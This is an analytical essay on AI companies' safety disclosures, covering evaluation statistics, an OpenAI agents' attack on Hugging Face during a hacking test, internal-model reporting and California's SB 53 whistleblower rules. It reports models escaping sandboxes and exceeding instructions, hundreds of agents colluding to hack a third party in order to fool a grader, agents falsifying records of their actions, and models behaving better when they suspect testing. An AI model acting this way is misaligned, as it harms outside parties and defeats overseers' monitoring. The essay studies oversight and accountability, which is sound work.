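The attack success rate is 3% for one attempt but 78% for 50 attempts. A company that reports only the first figure makes its safeguards look much stronger than they would be against an attacker who keeps trying. In tests of ability, a company could make its model look more capable by letting it try a problem many times and reporting the best attempt.

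Scores are more meaningful when readers can compare them with what people can do. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which the UK AI Security Institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. This comparison lets readers who know nothing about hacking understand why the result is worrying, but it would be stronger if the institute had timed experts on the same simulation instead of estimating.

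Anthropic relied on participants' own judgments when it tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help scientists with difficult biological problems. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said that they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. In another, 14 of 16 said so. This is much weaker evidence than a comparison with a second group that attempted the task without the model, because people are not very good at guessing how long unfamiliar work would have taken them.

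Results also need some indication of uncertainty. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and gave its models more than 1,800 tasks inside it. Most of the tasks could not be solved without breaking out.

| Model | Share of tasks in which it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
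| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four tasks out of 1,800. If each model tried each task once, the margin of error on the difference would be a little over one percentage point, so the difference is too small to show that Mythos 5.2 is better behaved. The fall from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance.

Another laboratory could reproduce the sandbox test perfectly and still get a misleading result about how dangerous the model is. Suspicion of being tested was more common in Mythos 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's real behaviour harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts from in-house use and studies of the model's inner workings.

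### Which result would have changed the decision?

Companies rarely state in advance what score would change their decision. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

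Anthropic gave readers a good deal of evidence about Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also made persistent errors of judgement, such as citing studies with only superficial relevance and overestimating the originality of small variations.

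Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but complains that readers don't know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". They can't tell whether 30 days would be enough if 15 isn't, or whether a feasibility score of 5 would count or it would have to be 8. Without a stated number, a company can always describe a higher score as a modest improvement on the last model. The estimate rose by nearly 80% between two models released less than two months apart, and several more increases of that size would add up to a very large change even if none seemed decisive at the time.

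Developers might train a model to stay just below a fixed number, and the test behind it can turn out to measure the wrong thing. OpenAI uses a description instead. It rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. This is more concrete than CB-2 because testers can try it on real software, although OpenAI still has to decide how many systems count as "many".

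Companies could combine the two approaches by stating before the tests which results would make them presume that a model had crossed the threshold. They could still conclude otherwise but would have to explain why. This would also answer Mowshowitz's criticism in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomous AI research had become too easy and that the company was "going on vibes".

Publishing such a rule would not help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic published the number of days, the feasibility scores and the model's general weaknesses without revealing any laboratory procedures, so companies evidently can report useful numbers about dangerous biology.

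### Did Claude double the speed of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research. Its *System Card* (September 2026) gives two reasons: the model was far from able to replace Anthropic's research staff, and the company's own data showed no "sustained" doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Once a model reaches it, the policy's rules on outside review and on delaying development can apply.

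**The measure.** Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Opus 5 scored 162.1, for example, and Fable 5 scored 161. The speed-up is a ratio:

speed-up = index points gained per year now ÷ index points gained per year in an earlier period

This ratio doesn't show what caused the speed-up, which could also come from hiring more researchers or buying more computers. Anthropic has to use its judgement to estimate the "AI-attributable" part, which is the share that came from its staff's use of Claude.

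Anthropic both took the internal measurements and interpreted them. It could also draw on surveys of its employees, but these are poor evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's best internal model in October estimated that they were around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

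Anthropic wrote in the card that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) reports that, for its part of that testing, it had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about concepts. METR worked without pay. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

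METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. But METR said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic's sentence is accurate, since METR's findings could be consistent with the decision without confirming it. But a hurried reader would probably take the sentence as a stronger endorsement than METR gave.

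### The answer six weeks later

METR then got much better access. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It published its findings on 5 November.

| Source of the estimate | Estimated speed-up | Models included |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 card, September | At least 1.5 times, by Mowshowitz's account | Not stated in his account |
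| Haiku 5.5 card, autumn | 1.7 times | Fewer unreleased models than METR used |
| METR, November | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Released and newer unreleased models |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but said this figure was very uncertain.

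A rough calculation from these figures suggests that AI alone had made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold of two. A speed-up of 1.9 times is an increase of 0.9 over the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.4, which is above the threshold. So the best estimate narrowly supports Anthropic, but the evidence can't rule out that it had crossed that level.

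The difference in baselines adds to the doubt. In its broader conclusion, METR compares the current pace of progress with that of March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in the later period, the speed-up relative to the policy's baseline is larger than 1.9. But METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the models' real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to mark.

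In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. When Anthropic decided a few days later that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold, Mowshowitz accused the company of "gaslighting" its readers. He conceded that METR's estimate included a newer internal model than the one behind Mythos 5.2, but thought the two were close enough in ability for the estimate to matter.

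Anthropic's September decision is easier to defend. METR's estimate was for October and included models that were still in training, or had only just finished, when the Opus 5.5 card came out. Anthropic also wrote "sustained", and a company can't know at once whether a faster pace will last. But it didn't say in its executive summary how close it was to the threshold. One line, such as "We estimate 1.5 times or more, and the threshold is two", would have left readers much less surprised in November.

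Outsiders can't redo the calculation because they don't have Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models. From the released models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down.

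Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a less convincing one for withholding everything that would help the public judge whether Anthropic is applying its own policy correctly. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

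### Levels of outside assurance

METR's two reviews of Anthropic differed so much in depth that calling both "external testing" is not very informative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for showing how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At each higher level, they depend less on the company's word. At the fourth, they would verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them.

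Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Auditors don't yet have the technology for the highest levels. For instance, nobody can reliably prove that a company has shown auditors every large model it is training.

Under the proposed audits, auditors would examine a company's products, its in-house use of models, its protections against model theft and how it makes safety decisions. They would compare all this with the company's claims and with agreed standards. METR's test of Opus 5.5 was not an audit by that definition, because METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its policy. The study published in November involved far deeper access but dealt with only one question.

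The scale would be most useful if companies printed the level next to the claim. Anthropic could have written that METR had tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days without checking the policy threshold, and readers would have known how much weight to give "external testing". An auditor would also need the right to publish its overall conclusion without the company's approval. In November, Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report. METR could disclose only what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether a conclusion depended on that material. Readers could at least learn that material was missing, which they can't when a company edits a summary before publication.

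Audits would not remove the need for good system cards. An auditor can confirm confidentially that the data support a figure of 1.9, but the public still needs the figure, the threshold and the margin of error to understand what was confirmed. An auditor also cannot stop a release unless a law or contract grants that power. Transformer raised the same problem with government testing of GPT-5.5, since OpenAI had no obligation to heed the UK AI Security Institute.

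## Disclosure of unreleased models and of the incidents of 2026

A company writes a system card when it releases a model. If the company uses the model in-house for months first, or never releases it, outsiders may hear nothing about it, even while the model writes the company's code and runs its experiments. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and had a system card. The other model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so under normal practice it would never have had a card.

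### What release-day reports miss

A company could add a section on in-house models to each system card. This would be convenient because the card already exists, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the section would probably cover only the work that went into the model being released. In-house models also do general research and help evaluate other models, and this work may be unrelated to any release. The disclosures would also end if the company stopped publishing system cards.

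Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its internal models changes significantly. A model used inside a company has no launch date to tie a report to, and it can keep changing as staff train it further or connect it to new tools. They haven't settled what "significantly" means, but one suggestion they discuss is to require an update when something undermines the company's published argument that its in-house use is safe. A quarter in which little changed would then need only a short report.

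SB 53 and the EU Code already make companies tell officials something about internal use, but neither specifies what information to include. Charnock and colleagues offer a list of questions in four categories:

- Capabilities: how the internal models relate to those on sale, how they score on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's in-house computing goes to them.
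- Usage: which tasks the models do, whether they work unsupervised for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: what monitoring and other safeguards the company applies, and whether anyone has seriously tried to get around them.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, how staff report problems and what the company will do if a model misbehaves.

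If the answers showed that an internal model is a variant of one on sale, for example, outsiders could guess what safety training it had. If they showed that the model works for days without a person checking, outsiders would know that a mistake could go unnoticed for that long.

Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions for companies that find the full list too much: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it will respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the training process people review. They chose these partly because answering them would place little burden on companies, though the last might still be awkward for a company where people review little of the process.

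### OpenAI's post of 20 July

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is a good test of the list because it concerns a model used only inside the company. The model could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it behaved in ways that OpenAI hadn't predicted from its tests, and the company suspended access until it had better safeguards.

| Category | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
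|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found a better way to train a small language model | Its relation to models on sale, and its scores on standard tests |
| Usage | Limited, monitored use, with examples of research tasks | The number of users, and how much of the model's work people reviewed |
| Safety mitigations | New tests based on the failures, more training, and a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user | How often the monitor misses something |
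| Governance | OpenAI paused access and later restored some of it | Who decided, on what dates, and which uses were forbidden |

In one of the failures, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model got out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people working on the same problem had already seen the idea and used it. A later entry by a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing, built on OpenAI's post and credited it. OpenAI did not disclose the escape until weeks later.

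OpenAI was most informative about safeguards, though it gave few numbers. It replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if the command hadn't timed out. Of the four priority questions, OpenAI answered the safeguards question well and partly answered those about abilities and monitoring. It didn't say how much of its training process people review.

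OpenAI wrote in the post that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since it restored access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that its agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The statement may well have been accurate, because it concerned a model in use with the new safeguards on, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test with those safeguards off. The people who wrote it may not have known about the investigation. But readers of the post that day would have had a much more reassuring picture of OpenAI's unreleased models than the company's own security staff had.

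The proposal by Charnock and colleagues might not have covered the attack either. It applies to models that do privileged work for the company, and a model that is only being tested does no such work, so a company reading the proposal literally could leave that model out. A reporting rule written after July 2026 should also cover models in training and under test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

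The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them cheat. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another, and some reach the internet. By about 26 May an internal team has noticed some of this. |
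| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service, and take it offline. |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
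| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, without knowing who was behind it. It had stopped the intrusion by itself. According to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, it learned of OpenAI's role only the following week. OpenAI found out partly by accident. Its staff had discovered Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled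 them while dealing with the attack.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to find out that its agents were involved. It then disclosed this quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gave no date.

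The earlier warnings are harder to excuse. By 21 July, about eight weeks had passed since an internal team first noticed agents misusing the message board and the internet, and 16 days since responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. These events were separate from the attack, so they don't count as a delay in reporting it. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand what the message board was or why it mattered. Because a company can't disclose problems its leaders don't understand, it would have been useful to know how OpenAI's staff report problems internally, which Charnock and colleagues want companies to describe.

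### How long the companies took

Other announcements soon followed OpenAI's. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Meta also disclosed a breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

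| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | First public disclosure | Delay from event to the company's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model posts to GitHub | Several weeks or more before 20 July | Soon after the post | Unclear | Unclear | 20 July, by OpenAI | At least several weeks |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Yes, date unclear | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI followed on 21 July | 10 days |
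| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April onwards | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Meta's breakout | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Within days of 21 July, by Meta | Unclear |

The shortest delay in disclosure was for the only incident that a victim had already made public. Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI and would probably have identified the company soon. OpenAI took far longer to disclose the GitHub escape, which nobody outside the company was about to expose. The difference may be a coincidence, and OpenAI had a reason to hurry regardless of what Hugging Face did, because other companies needed to know about the danger.

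It is also hard to tell from this table how fast the companies acted once they knew. Anthropic may have discovered the April breach in late July and disclosed it promptly, or it may have known since April and kept quiet for three months. The discovery date is the most useful one for judging a company's honesty, but usually only the company knows it.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) described its statement of 21 July as preliminary and kept adding dated updates to it. Leaving the original text online was good practice, because readers can compare the versions.

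OpenAI first attributed the incident to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like a forthcoming product. A week later, it said the second model was a prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. It promised to notify the owners directly but didn't name the services.

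The July statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the unusual activity internally. The August report describes alerts in June and early July that did not lead OpenAI to stop the tests permanently. It also traces the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* stressed in its headline. OpenAI could hardly have reconstructed all this by 21 July. Still, someone who read only the first statement would have thought the agents' behaviour was new and that OpenAI had caught it quickly.

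### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour: two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts their analysis at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37.

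Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

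The first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one. For that visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set for the last visit. To check that set, they took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They say each return visit led them to revise the findings substantially. A company that allowed only the first two-day visit could still have advertised an "independent investigation".

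They corrected the public account in three important ways.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One or two agents were previously thought to be responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

In July, OpenAI wrote that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. Many knew their task was impossible, so correct answers were of little use to them.

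From the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway because they thought it would help the other agents. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

The agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts they did so successfully in small trials. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent do this on a large scale, though they can't rule it out. System cards depend on tests like ExploitGym and on records like these, so if models learn to falsify the records, a company could publish a wrong score in good faith.

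The investigation had serious limits, several of which OpenAI set. The investigators could not run the research model, which was responsible for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. To protect its intellectual property, it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The agreed questions excluded the events of May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how it handled the incident.

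The outsiders could therefore confirm what the agents did but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. The evidence of missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The company deserves credit for publishing it, but nobody independent has checked that it is complete. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to verify it.

The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, because there was far too much material for three people to read. They caught the model making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. They noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have. They acknowledge that the model's involvement in the attack could have biased its analysis, but without AI help they could not have covered this much material in six days.

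The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and outside researchers to lead or review future investigations of the worst ones. METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues could do neither with the research model, so they can describe its behaviour much better than they can explain where that behaviour came from.

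### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's law requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most accounts conclude that the Hugging Face attack was not one. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and there is no sign of catastrophic damage.

*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the remaining kind of incident as a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", with no injury required. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

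KQED takes the first condition to exclude the attack, because the agents were taking a safety test. That conclusion seems hasty, because "this behavior" in the law refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to test whether models could exploit software flaws, which isn't obviously a test of deception. The agents' attempts to falsify their own records could also count as deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, although in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the falsification targeted the automatic marker, not people.

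OpenAI has a better argument under the second condition. It could say that breaking into one company to cheat on a test doesn't show a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. Someone could reply that 700 agents cooperating in an attack nobody had ordered does show such a risk. The attack was probably not reportable, but the condition's wording is loose enough that a stricter regulator could disagree.

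A report would not have informed the public in any case, because these reports are confidential. If the 15-day deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file, two weeks after it told the public.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

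OpenAI wants California to require companies to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and testing. As quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it defines these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". It also wants better protection against models that get around a developer's own controls.

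This would bring the Hugging Face attack within the law without requiring a death. Several other events would still fall outside OpenAI's definition of a serious incident. The model that posted to GitHub did not reveal anyone else's secrets, and the agents that took over OpenAI's internal service in June had not yet attacked a third party. Both events were warnings of what came next, so a law meant to catch problems early should cover them.

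The proposed sentence also calls for monitoring by companies, but not for disclosure. OpenAI already had some monitoring in June, and it produced an alert, but staff let the test continue. Hugging Face's chief executive was asking for a duty to disclose, which would help the next victim more than monitoring would.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often criticised OpenAI's lobbying, welcomed the request. He wrote that policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI. A Business Insider writer was more cynical, pointing out that the company could now boast of how good its unreleased models were at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. Both views can be true, and the amendment should be judged on its text.

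OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By 9 September he was calling it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It is unclear whether lawmakers have since acted on OpenAI's proposal.

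### What a company's silence means

In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models. It listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers as companies that had revealed nothing similar, and warned that this did not rule out incidents at those companies. Meta disclosed its breakout within days.

A company with no reported incidents may have had none. It may isolate its tests better, run fewer of them, or have models that stop when they hit a barrier, as OpenAI says its earlier models did.

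It may also have had incidents that it didn't notice. OpenAI has a large security team, but it learned of the most serious attack by its agents only after the victim had announced it. If Hugging Face had been worse at spotting intruders, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect the attack to its agents. A smaller developer whose agents attacked a less careful company might never find out.

A company may also know about an incident and choose not to disclose it. No law clearly required OpenAI to announce the Hugging Face attack, and other developers are just as free to stay silent about similar events. They also have reasons to do so, since OpenAI faced investigations and a lawsuit after it disclosed the attack. According to The Decoder, METR had collected 44 cases of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or making up results, and OpenAI reported about 80 losses of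 control to California's Attorney General. The two figures count different things, but both are much larger than the handful of incidents that companies have publicly described in any detail.

Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore penalise those that search hardest and publish most. A company with no incidents to report could make its record more informative by stating which models and dates its search covered, how many transcripts it reviewed, and what it counted as an incident. OpenAI showed that such a search is possible when, after July, it went back through millions of past runs looking for misbehaviour. Under the 90-day schedule that Charnock and colleagues propose, a company would have to publish a report even if it had found no incidents, and others could then check that claim.

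## Employees and public pressure, from 2024 to late 2026

When a company keeps quiet about a problem with its models, its employees may be the only other people who know. Whether they can tell anyone depends on their contracts, the law and what happens to colleagues who speak up.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke its terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For some, this was worth millions of dollars.

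The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. William Saunders, a researcher who had resigned that February, later told a Senate committee that if you didn't sign, you would "lose all the equity you had in the company", as quoted by San Francisco Public Press. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban also bound the company. It also dropped the ban from its standard exit papers.

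The fact that OpenAI had never carried out the threat is a weak defence, because people who stayed silent to keep their shares gave the company no reason to take them. After the change, former employees could say publicly that they thought OpenAI was reckless, but they still couldn't disclose its confidential information, such as a test result that had worried them.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

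On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and the signatories pointed out that many of the risks they worried about broke no law. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
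2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

In response, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment, and neither company accepted the four promises as written.

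The last promise was going to be the hardest to get, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. The signatories tried to limit that discretion by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed. A company might still reasonably fear that one employee with poor judgement would publish its most valuable secrets.

### Whom SB 53 protects

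Part of the second demand became law in California almost sixteen months later, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The law gives the most protection to "covered employees", the staff whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text published on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees for making certain reports to certain people, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from early 2026, explains how these protections fit with California's older whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry.

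| Person | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem |
| Any other employee | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it |
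| Contractor or outside evaluator | Nothing under these provisions | Nobody |

In each case the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the report is true. The table does not list journalists or outside safety organisations such as METR.

A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. It must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. LawAI noticed that employees can use the channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore follow the rules, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

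If employees who sue show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order temporary relief quickly, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees. Fines are capped at $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for SB 53's other rules. LawAI expects damages to be the larger deterrent, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds the law's remedies ambiguous and predicts long, expensive litigation over them.

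### Did late amendments leave most staff out?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the last weeks before the bill passed, legislators replaced that language with the narrower definition. San Francisco Public Press reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, could not recall the reasons for the late amendments, and that his office would not say who had taken part. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and called the narrowing "concerning".

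Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Companies had worried about employees revealing trade secrets, and he thought that protecting too many people would lead to more abuse. That is a better reason to limit what information people may disclose than to exclude contractors from reporting a danger confidentially to the Attorney General, who is unlikely to pass trade secrets to a competitor.

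A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger", which can exist before anyone gets hurt, so the newspaper goes too far when it says that the law protects nobody until harm has occurred. The confusion probably comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, most kinds of which require harm. In this part of the law, that term determines which employees are covered, not what they can report.

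The amendments still protect some employees outside the safety team, so the claim that they shut out nearly everyone also needs qualifying. An engineer on another team is protected when reporting that the company has broken its safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk, because both are now illegal. The same engineer has no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, which is the problem the "Right to Warn" signatories raised. Contractors, who do much of the industry's red-teaming, get no protection.

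It is also unclear which employees the law covers. LawAI suggests that a court could include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. Before deciding whether to speak, an employee has to guess which reading a judge would choose and whether the danger meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A risk of 49 deaths would not meet it.

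The public will learn little from these reports directly. The Attorney General must report on them to the legislature and the governor but leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or compromise an employee's confidentiality, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

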